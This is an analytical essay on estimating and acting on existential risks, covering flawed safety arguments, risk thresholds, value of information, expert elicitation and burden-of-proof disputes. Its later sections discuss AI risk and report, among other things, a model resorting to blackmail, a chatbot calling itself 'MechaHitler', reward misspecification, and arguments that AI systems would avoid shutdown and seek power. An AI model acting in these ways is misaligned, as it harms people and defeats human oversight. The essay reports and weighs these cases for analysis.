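
The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one of them multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. That turns the formula into:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

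The upright bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument. Since the first product can't be negative, P(X) is at least as large as the second one:

P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) P(not A)

This puts a floor under the estimate, however small the reported figure is. In the example Ord and colleagues give, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The floor is one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Here are some other values:

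| Reported risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 1 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 10 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 1.45 percent |

Lowering a reported figure that is already far below the floor achieves nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that a particle collider would destroy the Earth with a black hole. Nobody can be nearly that sure that the argument behind such a figure is correct.

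Ord and colleagues treat retraction rates as a lower bound on how often scientific arguments are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Journals in one large medical database retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 percent if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a separate count, most retractions were for honest errors. Ord and colleagues also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of those errors were presumably harmless, and physicists may be more careful than doctors, so this is only a rough guide to the chance of a serious flaw in a risk assessment.

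They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft on its way to Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
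- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside.

The argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations are all adequate. If the chance of adequacy is 99.9 percent for the theory and 99 percent each for the model and the calculations, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 2 percent. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. One collider safety analysis needed around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

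The harder number to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that they have little idea what it should be for colliders. If you find a mistake in a proof that something is safe, you go back to whatever probability you would have assigned without the proof, which for an alien invasion may still be minute. Someone who assigns 10 percent to both P(not A) and P(X | not A), without arguing for either number, can get any risk up to 1 percent.

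In general, a mistake in an estimate could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But an estimate of one in a billion has little room to fall, so nearly any correction raises it. High estimates move down instead. Suppose Maya's argument for a 1 percent risk has an even chance of being flawed, and the committee would put the risk at 0.01 percent without it. The overall estimate is then about 0.5 percent, which is below the 1 percent threshold.

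The floor doesn't forbid everything, even though you can't prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do that, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. A second, independent argument for safety also lowers the floor. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The floor then falls to one in a billion, if the risk when both fail is still 1 in 1,000.

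Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million. This is because the remaining 10 percent chance that the right answer is one in a million accounts for almost all of the average.

For a funder with a 1 percent threshold, the correction often doesn't change the decision. Raising a risk from one in a billion to one in a million still leaves it 10,000 times smaller than the threshold. The correction changes decisions mainly when the funder has calculated a much lower threshold, such as the 1 in 400,000 for the asteroid proposal, or when the argument is weak and the reported risk is close to the threshold, as in the last row of the table.

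### Dropping the programme without dropping the research

The committee's average of 0.51 percent is a reason not to buy the programme. Whether the committee should also stop studying the pathogen depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning more before deciding.

Suppose the programme costs $1 billion and removes 0.25 percent of the risk. This is the only case in the last section where 1 percent was the right threshold, so the problems that follow don't come from choosing the wrong threshold. If the catastrophe were otherwise certain, the programme would save 20 million people, compared with 200,000 for the health programmes.

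| Estimate | Risk | Lives the programme saves | Compared with health programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk model | 0.01 percent | 2,000 | 198,000 fewer |
| High-risk model | 5 percent | 1,000,000 | 800,000 more |
| Average | 0.51 percent | about 102,000 | about 98,000 fewer |

If the committee has to choose now, it should pay for the health programmes. But suppose it could first find out for certain which model is right. There is a 90 percent chance that it would learn the risk is low and carry on with the health programmes, having gained nothing. There is a 10 percent chance that it would learn the risk is high, switch to the pathogen programme and save 800,000 more people. The expected gain is:

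0.1 × 800,000 = 80,000 lives

At $5,000 a life, that is worth $400 million. A committee that treated "below 1 percent" as a reason to stop considering the programme would lose this value, even though it would be right about the programme.

Real studies make mistakes. Take a review with the same error rates as the one Tom's committee ordered earlier: it raises the alarm 80 percent of the time if the high-risk model is right, and 10 percent if the low-risk model is. After an alarm, the committee's credence in the high-risk model rises from 10 to 47 percent and its average estimate of the risk to about 2.4 percent, so it buys the programme. The gain from true alarms, minus the loss from false ones, is:

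0.1 × 0.8 × 800,000 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 198,000 ≈ 46,000 lives

So the errors remove a bit less than half of the value. A less accurate review can lose all of it. If it raises the alarm 60 percent of the time when the risk is high and 40 percent when it is low, an alarm lifts the average estimate only to about 0.7 percent, which is still below the 1 percent threshold. The committee would then turn the programme down whatever the review found, so it should not pay for the review.

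The reviewers may also fail to find anything relevant, which is quite likely when the catastrophe has never happened. If the better review has only a one in four chance of producing a usable result, its value falls to about 11,500 lives, or $58 million. The result also has to arrive while the committee still has money to move and the programme still has time to work.

Another danger might have the same average risk as this pathogen, 0.51 percent, but with the figure known from long experience of similar events. Neither danger justifies buying a programme against it. Unlike a study of the pathogen, a study of the second danger couldn't change that decision, so it would be worth nothing. A rule based only on the average doesn't distinguish between the two risks.

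Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite a study whose researchers were 90 percent confident that the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001 and 7 percent a year. Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers tend to reduce such a range to one number, or to decide that so little is known that they can ignore the risk. The midpoint of this range is 3.5 percent on a linear scale but about 0.08 percent on a logarithmic one, so a funder with a threshold of 1 percent a year could place the risk above or below it, depending on the scale.

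They think an upper end as high as 7 percent is a reason to give the risk more attention. That is a good argument for research but a weaker one for an expensive programme, which should also depend on how likely the values near 7 percent are. If the upper end alone decided funding, a researcher could get more money by giving a wider range. The range is also for the chance of a nuclear war, and many nuclear wars wouldn't end humanity.

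### Splitting and merging risks

A committee using a 1 percent rule can drop several risks one at a time that it would keep if it considered them together. Suppose it lists ten ways an engineered pandemic could start, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing extinction. Because no two of them can both happen, their probabilities add up to 5 percent.

A rule that depends on how the scenarios are grouped is easier to trust than it looks, because what the money does usually determines the right grouping. If one $1 billion programme removes 0.25 percent of the risk from all ten scenarios, it saves a million lives in expectation, five times as many as the health programmes. Better masks for hospital staff might work like this, since they help whatever the disease. If each scenario needs its own $1 billion programme, each programme saves only 100,000 lives in expectation, and the committee should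 turn down all ten.

The best grouping for estimating a risk may be different again. Beard and colleagues recommend breaking a risk down into mutually exclusive threats, so that other people can see the reasoning and update one part of it when new evidence comes in. A committee can do that and still add the parts together before comparing the total with a threshold. But it should check whether the total is inflated, because people tend to give an event a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen. An advocate who names ten scenarios may therefore get a larger sum than one who asks a single question about pandemics.

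Catastrophes also don't divide neatly by cause. Beard and colleagues note that a global catastrophe usually combines a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to respond. A programme to maintain food supplies after a collapse would lower the risk from several triggers, but if a funder assesses nuclear war, volcanoes and pandemics separately, the programme might fall below the 1 percent threshold each time.

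### How researchers arrived at the published figures

All of these calculations need probabilities as inputs. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and rated ten methods of estimating such risks on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness of the results. The ten included a few methods that nobody had yet used for this purpose.

The methods that scored best overall were hard to use. One was the Bayesian network, a diagram of how the parts of a system affect each other, with a probability for every link. Researchers had used these networks to model catastrophic floods but not to study existential risk directly. The easy methods, such as giving your own opinion or extending a simple curve, scored much worse on rigour and on handling uncertainty. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute saw this as a general pattern and concluded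 that there are no short cuts to good risk analysis. Beard, Rowe and Fox replied in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) that they accepted the trade-off but thought the field could easily improve on both quality and ease of use.

Much of what Beard and colleagues criticised would have been easy to fix. A few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how sure they are, but few of the experts who gave their opinions mentioned having done any. They tended to give precise figures and hedge them with vague language. One author openly chose the evidence for his nuclear war estimate to avoid seeming alarmist. Researchers on existential risk often cite a figure for giant volcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider pessimistic. In general, Beard and colleagues found that people in the field kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed.

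How someone asks experts for an estimate can matter as much as the method. The review describes an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural outbreak that would kill a billion people. At first they tended to dispute that it could happen. He pointed to other kinds of natural catastrophe, asked for a fundamental reason why disease was different, and had them work out what such a disease would be like. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. Only one still thought the outbreak was impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop it. A committee that had accepted the first answers would have recorded a probability of about zero.

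Surveys have another trap. Many people estimate the risk from AI in two stages, the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance of extinction if it does. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying the two median answers can give a very different result from the median of each person's own total. Take three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance it arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | Total |
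|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.09 percent |
| Ben | 20 percent | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| Cleo | 1 percent | 50 percent | 0.5 percent |

The median answer to each question is 20 percent, and multiplying these medians gives 4 percent. The median of the totals is 0.5 percent, and their average is about 1.5 percent. The same expert answers therefore put the risk above the 1 percent threshold on two of these methods and below it on the other.

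Many of the 67 figures may not be suitable for comparison with an extinction threshold. Baum noticed that most of the studies estimated the chance of an event but not the chance that it would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. People also produce figures for different purposes. One came from an economist who needed a rate for discounting future costs, and another from an astronomer who wanted to warn the public. Rowe and Beard observe that ranking two risks requires only knowing which is more likely, and that an agreed upper or lower bound may be enough to get different groups to work together. A cut-off requires more precision than either. If an estimate could be off by a factor of ten, a risk of 0.5 percent might be reported as anything from 0.05 to 5 percent, which could put it on either side of a 1 percent threshold.

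### When a fixed line is defensible

A 1 percent rule can work fairly well even with poor estimates, because mistakes near the threshold do relatively little harm. In the pathogen example, a programme against a 1.1 percent risk saves 220,000 lives, and the health programmes save 200,000. A committee that wrongly puts the risk at 0.9 percent and drops the programme loses 20,000 lives in expectation, a tenth of what its money achieves. Recording a 5 percent risk as 0.01 percent loses 800,000. Staff should therefore spend some time on whether a risk could be several percent, rather than months on whether it is 0.8 or 1.2 percent.

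If no credible estimate is above the line, a fixed rule does no harm. Had the high-risk model given 0.8 percent instead of 5, a study to decide between the two models couldn't have made the programme worth funding, and the committee could justifiably have dropped the subject. A credible estimate has to account for the chance of a flaw in the analysis. Spending should also be about equally effective against each risk the committee compares, since the break-even line moves with f and B. Someone should decide how to group the risks before anyone has seen the probabilities.

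When credible estimates fall on both sides of 1 percent, the committee needs a separate, lower threshold for research. A $10 million review costs as much as saving 2,000 people through health programmes. With the error rates of the better review above, and assuming it produces a result, the review is worth its cost once the committee's credence in the high-risk model reaches about 3.3 percent, which makes the average risk about 0.17 percent. On these figures, the programme is worth funding above 1 percent and the review is worth funding between 0.17 and 1 percent. Below 0.17 percent, the committee can stop considering the pathogen. Doctors use test and treatment thresholds in the same way.

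The lower line isn't fixed either. It would fall if the review were cheaper or more accurate, and rise if the high-risk model gave 2 percent instead of 5. But it shows how a committee can refuse Maya her $1 billion programme and still owe her a review, provided she can give the committee some reason to take the high-risk model seriously.

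## Whether those who assert a risk must prove it first

If the committee owes Maya a review only when she can give some reason for concern, it has to decide what counts as a reason. Thorstad thinks that people who worry about existential risk often give a probability instead of a reason. He called this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in a December 2025 post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. Chappell, one of his two examples, objected in a comment on a copy of the post on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, and the two were soon arguing about who had the burden of proof.

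### Why so much depends on the time of perils

Thorstad's main example of a claim that needs more support is the time of perils hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will soon become very low. People often trace the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and suddenly acquiring the means to destroy themselves. Some would learn to limit how they used this power, and others would die out.

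In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the 2022 working paper in which Thorstad discussed the hypothesis, he shows what happens without it. Assume that every century of human life has the same value v and the same probability r of ending in extinction. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk has a probability of f × r of saving humanity. If it does, humanity gets this century and an average of (1 − r) ÷ r more, which makes 1 ÷ r centuries in total. So the project is worth:

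f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The level of risk, r, cancels out, so halving a 20 percent risk and halving a 2 percent risk are both worth half a century of human life. When the risk is higher, the project is more likely to save humanity, but something else will probably kill everyone sooner.

Thorstad then tries assumptions that are kinder to the project. If it cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century as well as this one, it is still worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20 percent. Its value rises if later centuries have more people with better lives, but a high risk still holds it down. The time of perils hypothesis can make it enormous, provided the risk falls soon and falls a long way. These are some results from his formula, starting from a risk of 20 percent a century:

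| How long the 20 percent risk lasts | Risk per century after that | Further centuries humanity can expect |
|---|---|---|
| for ever | 20 percent | 4 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01 percent | about 120 |
| 3 centuries | 1 percent | about 53 |
| 3 centuries | 0.01 percent | about 5,100 |

If you give 1 percent credence to the bottom row and 99 percent to the top one, you should expect about 55 centuries. With a credence of 1 in 100,000 in the bottom row, you should expect 4.05. So it matters a great deal whether the right credence is closer to 1 percent or to 1 in 100,000.

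Some people have argued for the hypothesis directly. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* page quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who gives seven reasons to think the risk will approach zero within a few centuries. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would stop diseases. Neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter. Local factories could rebuild after a disruption, and colonies in space would outlast a disaster on Earth. Safe AI systems would block dangerous ones. Finally, advanced technology could keep a policy, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction enforced by AI police, in place for billions of years.

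These are real reasons, which is what Thorstad asks for, but they are hard to turn into a probability. Most depend on technologies that nobody has built, and new technologies may bring new dangers. The same AI police could also keep a dictatorship in power for ever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Thorstad's argument, step by step

In Thorstad's account, the gambit is a way of answering a critic who has made two points:

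1. The claim isn't very plausible before anyone looks at the evidence, so it deserves a low prior.
2. Its supporters haven't offered enough evidence to move anyone far from that prior.

Instead of disputing either point, the supporters reply that the claim surely deserves some "nontrivial" probability, perhaps 1 percent, and that this is enough when so much is at stake. Thorstad doesn't object to multiplying the probability by the stakes, but he asks where the 1 percent came from.

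One of his examples is the passage in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* where Chappell uses a 1 percent credence to show that unlikely models can dominate an average. The other is from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01 percent chance to a future with 10<sup>52</sup> happy people and so expects at least 10<sup>48</sup>. The blogger adds that there might be a one in a trillion chance of a far larger number.

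Thorstad thinks the default probability for a strong claim about the far future should be tiny, because most such claims contradict each other. No more than 100 incompatible futures can each have a probability of 1 percent, and it is easy to describe thousands. This is a good argument about detailed stories, but it applies less clearly to "the risk will fall and stay low", which covers a huge number of them. However, the versions of that hypothesis that produce the biggest numbers are also detailed stories.

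He also warns that supporters weaken their argument each time they make this move. They might use it for the time of perils, the size of the future population, and the moral theory that gives them reason to care. If an argument needs eight independent claims and each gets 1 percent, the probability that all eight are true is 10<sup>−16</sup>. This is below 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, the limit under which the philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore any probability, and most critics of Pascal's mugging would consider his limit very low.

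For someone who follows expected value strictly, the effect of these discounts depends on the starting figure. Twelve claims at 1 percent each would reduce Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth to a hundred-millionth of a life, but they would reduce 10<sup>52</sup> lives only to 10<sup>28</sup>, which is still absurdly large. The 10<sup>52</sup> figure therefore needs the most support, because someone who starts with it can be careless about every other claim and still reach an enormous expected value.

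### The time of carols

Thorstad illustrates his complaint with a parody, the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. In a variant, a dictator named Carol tortures all living things for a very long time. If a future deserves a 1 percent probability just because someone has described it and the stakes are high, then so do these.

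The model for this is an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. The objection is that you can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Imagining more gods on either side can't settle the matter. Thorstad thinks you have to ask which god is more likely to exist, and he says the same about possible futures.

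Chappell replied that his exception for possibilities that cancel each other out already covered this, and that he didn't find the carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. A commenter, David T, pointed out that Chappell gave no figure for the carols or argument for thinking them so unlikely. Chappell had simply found them implausible, as Thorstad does the stronger versions of the time of perils.

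David Mathers gave reasons for treating the two differently. The carols are far more specific, whereas the risk could fall in many ways. People have argued at length that existential risk is high today, and nobody has argued for the carols. He thought the most important difference was that people generally don't want humanity to die out, so they may work to lower the risk and keep it low, while there is no reason to expect many people to want endless carols. He also gave a little weight to the fact that the carols immediately sound silly to everyone.

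The point about motives is good but limited. People have long wanted to avoid wars without managing to stop them. To get a risk of 0.01 percent a century, they would have to want safety and also achieve it almost without exception for thousands of years. So Mathers gives a reason to rank the time of perils far above the carols, but not to assign it any particular probability. The parody does show that describing something isn't enough to give it a probability of 1 percent.

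### Whose prior counts

Chappell mainly complained that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell's post was about how expected value works, and the 1 percent was an illustration for readers whose own estimate was near that. He wasn't trying to convince anyone who thought the probability was negligible.

This seems a fair defence of the post. It also means that the post doesn't support the 1 percent figure, so a funder who wants to use that figure needs other grounds for it, such as Shulman's reasons.

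Chappell argued that reasonable people start out disagreeing about what is implausible. He found some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme. As he read them, they ruled out any settlement of other star systems within 2,000 years, and he couldn't imagine being that confident about technology even a few centuries ahead. He said that letting Thorstad treat his own prior as correct until someone supplies "extensive argument" against it is "just stacking the deck". He preferred a rule that anyone who wants to change another person's mind should offer them an argument.

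That rule treats both sides alike, and it works well for two philosophers, who don't have to agree. It helps a committee less, because the committee has one budget and has to use some number even if neither Tom nor Maya persuades the other. The committee can reasonably ask both of them where their priors came from. Thorstad's would come from the number of incompatible futures, and Chappell's partly from how badly people have predicted technology. The committee can compare those reasons without first deciding which prior is the default.

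Chappell also thinks that refusing to give any probability amounts to treating it as zero. This often happens in budgets, because a risk without a number is left out of the calculation. But someone who declines to pick a number can still support a review.

### Starting near 50 percent or starting low

People can start from very different priors without noticing. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, writing on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel, had the impression that some people who are very worried about AI start from a prior not far from 50 percent. They ask how the world would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone, as if they needed evidence to lower that number. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and feel that someone needs to persuade them to go higher. He added that it isn't clear how to choose a prior here, or even exactly what the word means, so he wasn't surprised that estimates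 vary so much.

He had also noticed that people in the field worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists have models they can check and records of how species coped with past temperature changes. Those who study AI risk have loose analogies, abstract arguments, experiments on systems that may be very unlike future ones, and a single example of intelligence evolving. When you first hear about a danger of either kind, you might reasonably give it a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. If you could then study it properly, you would have about a 90 percent chance of ending up less worried.

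Suppose there are ten such dangers, and researchers can determine whether five of them are real. On average, four or five of those will turn out to be harmless. The five that nobody can study stay at 10 percent, so they end up near the top of the list even though nobody has learned anything bad about them. Garfinkel thinks it can still be rational to concentrate on them. You may expect clearer thinking to reassure you, but until you can do it, you can't rule out that it would alarm you.

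This is right, but it applies equally to any starting estimate. If someone starts at 1 in 10,000 and nobody can study the danger, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000. The difficulty of studying a danger explains why the first estimate hasn't changed, but it isn't evidence that the estimate was right. To judge whether the field worries too much about AI, it is therefore more useful to ask why the first estimate was 10 percent than why it hasn't changed.

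A first guess is easier to justify for other risks than for AI. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel explained why the risk from nuclear war has something like a clear lower bound. Nuclear war has nearly happened before, scientists understand some of its effects on the climate, and it would be hard to be more than 99 percent sure that humanity would recover. He couldn't give a similar bound for AI. At the time, he thought the published arguments for prioritising AI were not decisive, but that AI might still be the best area to work on.

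He also told his audience to look out for "justification drift", where people keep the same priority while their reasons for it change. He had done this himself, worrying first about accidents with AI and later more about AI causing wars. Such a shift may be a sensible response to new arguments, or it may be a sign that nothing would change the conclusion. Asking people what they used to believe is an easy way to look into this.

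### Forecasts that sound too wild

If the burden of proof depends on where you start, it should be possible to estimate how much proof is needed. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to do this in 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a completely different kind of future, and put its probability at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century would be the most important in history. Many people found this too wild to believe without a very good argument, as he had at first.

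Karnofsky suggests that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, you can use the huge number of companies that weren't as your prior, and the burden is on her to explain what makes hers different.

A simple estimate of the chance that a given century is the most important starts from the number of centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But most past centuries saw hardly any new technology. If there is a 10 percent chance that people will found a lasting civilisation across the galaxy in the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has an average chance of 1 in 1,000 of being the one in which it happens. Karnofsky accepted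 that this was still about 100 times lower than his own figure, so he still had to justify the difference.

To estimate the chance that the technology would arrive, he looked at how long people had been trying to develop it. In the best-known simple formula for such cases, if people have failed at something for n years, the chance that they succeed within the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). After 65 years of AI research, that gives 19 percent for the next 15 years, compared with 0.3 percent if people had failed for 5,000 years. An Open Philanthropy report adapted this kind of formula to AI and estimated 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

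You can measure the burden by how strong the evidence has to be. To go from the report's 20 percent to Karnofsky's two thirds, you need evidence 8 times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't. To reach 15 percent for the most important century, you need evidence about 18,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false when you start from 1 in 100,000, but only about 180 times as likely when you start from 1 in 1,000. So two people who both say "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" may mean very different amounts of evidence.

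Karnofsky also answered two objections based on history. The first was that the economy has grown at a few percent a year for two centuries and doesn't suddenly change. He replied that growth has sped up over thousands of years, and that one projection of this longer trend has growth exploding between 2043 and 2065, though he didn't put much weight on the dates. The second objection was that technologists had always promised human-level AI soon. A review for Open Philanthropy found that most of the overconfident forecasts came from one period, 1956 to 1973.

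Karnofsky summed up these arguments in an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He wrote that they were mostly meant to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof", and that he knew of almost no specific arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100. This last remark comes close to burden-of-proof tennis. If few people have tried to argue for a late date, the shortage of arguments is very weak evidence about when the technology will arrive.

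Karnofsky thought many of the objections were too general. If you reject every claim of the form "my cause is hugely important" unless the evidence is overwhelming, you will reliably conclude that you don't live in the most important century, even if you do. That is true, but people in all the other centuries would be right to follow your rule. A better rule would accept weaker evidence, and the calculation above at least indicates how strong it should be.

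All of this concerns whether transformative AI will arrive. Progress since 2021 has made that easier to believe, but someone who accepts it can still think the AI will be safe.

### Claims that nobody can test

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with p(doom), for which there are no records to check. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* makes a similar complaint about estimates of future population, which an advocate can increase whenever an objection comes up, much as an astrologer can always promise struggle ahead.

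*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about existing AI systems, and they agree it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence.

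Yudkowsky and Soares say that training gives AI systems strange motives that only partly overlap with being helpful. Their evidence includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human, so these cases fit a theory of human-like motives better. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that, by that reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

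The comparison with cookies is not quite fair, because we know a lot about colleagues and hardly any of them are poisoners. Nobody has such experience with superintelligent AI. But it is true that an observation can't support a theory that would have fitted the opposite observation equally well. Suppose you give 20 percent credence to the theory that AI will turn hostile once it is powerful enough. If today's systems were 70 percent likely to be mostly friendly under that theory and 95 percent likely under the rival theory, seeing friendly systems should lower your credence to about 16 percent. If the likelihood were 95 percent under both theories, your credence should stay at 20 percent.

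In that last case the friendly behaviour doesn't support the optimists either. Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by finding problems and fixing them. They point out that chatbots became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Nobody has tested whether this would still work on a system that could resist being fixed. They expect a long period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they think people could learn from their mistakes during that time. People will be able to check this prediction at least partly before it is too late, so it is the kind of prediction Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for.

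A reader on the EA Forum, where the essay was also posted, objected that Barnett and colleagues would let only one kind of evidence count. Theoretical arguments do count as evidence, since engineers use theory to reject designs that nobody has built. But engineers' theories have usually passed many tests on other designs. A theory of AI motives that has passed hardly any tests might justify a credence of 1 percent that everyone will die, but not near certainty. The lack of tests is therefore a much stronger objection to the book's title than to the case for taking the risk seriously. It is an equally strong objection to near certainty that AI will be safe.

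### Does AI have a reason to seek power?

A sceptic can also leave priors alone and examine the arguments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, did this in June with one of the main arguments for existential risk from AI. Power is useful for almost any goal, the argument goes, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will seek it, and may take it from humanity for good. Thorstad says that people tend to run together three claims:

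- Power would help many kinds of agent to achieve their goals.
- Many kinds of agent would be likely to pursue power.
- Many would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument needs the last of these claims, but the usual evidence supports the weaker ones. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

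One way to fill the gap is to argue that AI systems will have badly wrong goals. Researchers have seen small versions of this. They rewarded one agent for opening chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that training will often go slightly wrong, but he argues that an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is no threat. He thinks the known examples fall far short of supporting the argument, and that many involve very simple systems.

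Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether, if it were superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and saying the right thing in a chat is different from doing it over a long task with real power. As Thorstad himself observes, a system that wanted to take over wouldn't help itself by saying so.

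Other researchers have tried to fill the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open. Shutdown closes off every option. If an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the values are assigned at random, shutdown will have the highest value only one time in ten.

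Thorstad has several objections to using this result as evidence of danger. Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as taking over the world, and a tendency to avoid it helps explain why a hostile AI would be hard to stop, but not why an AI would be hostile. He also points out that you could replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, which would solve the problem. If you reply that a clever agent wouldn't care how many ways there are to count sheep, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what it would do.

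His last objection is that nobody assigns values at random. He would help an old lady across the street, and the fact that there are many ways to rob, blackmail or murder her doesn't make him likely to do any of them. Training shapes an AI system's values too, so the number of possible bad values is weak evidence about how likely the system is to have one.

These are strong objections to the theorem as evidence of catastrophe. But Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish their claim, which is about what many kinds of agent would be likely to do. Somebody who puts the risk at 1 percent may not need the claim in that form, because a catastrophe might require only one sufficiently powerful system. To get to 1 percent, an advocate still needs some estimate of how often training goes badly wrong, and counting possible values doesn't provide one.

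Thorstad also makes a claim that needs support. He expects that a superintelligent system with imperfect training would reliably see that shutting itself down was better than taking power from humanity. Nobody has built such a system, and he defends his prediction mostly by comparing the system to decent people. A funder would need stronger support than this to drop AI risk rather than ask for better arguments.

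### Critics who say the heavier burden is theirs

Some critics of the field say they were the ones who faced unreasonable demands. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, a post from December 2021, describes how their paper criticising the study of existential risk went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. They had chosen about half of the reviewers expecting them to disagree. Cremer called the burden of proof on their claims "unbelievably high". She wrote that reviewers fought hard over the case for democracy despite a lot of evidence for it, while the field had adopted the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

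She also reported that senior researchers had tried to stop the paper because they feared losing money from effective altruist funders. Several funders replied that they wouldn't hold such criticism against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. One commenter blamed the paper instead, saying it took on too many subjects at once and often asserted that there was a case against the field's approach without making that case.

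Both explanations could be true, since a paper can have real faults and still get harsher treatment than an equally faulty one that supports the usual view. Cremer's account can't show which mattered more, because nobody gave the same reviewers a comparable paper supporting that view. Her best evidence is the comparison with ideas that the field accepted easily. A fair reply would have to find mistakes in her ideas and also show that those accepted ideas had better support than she thought.

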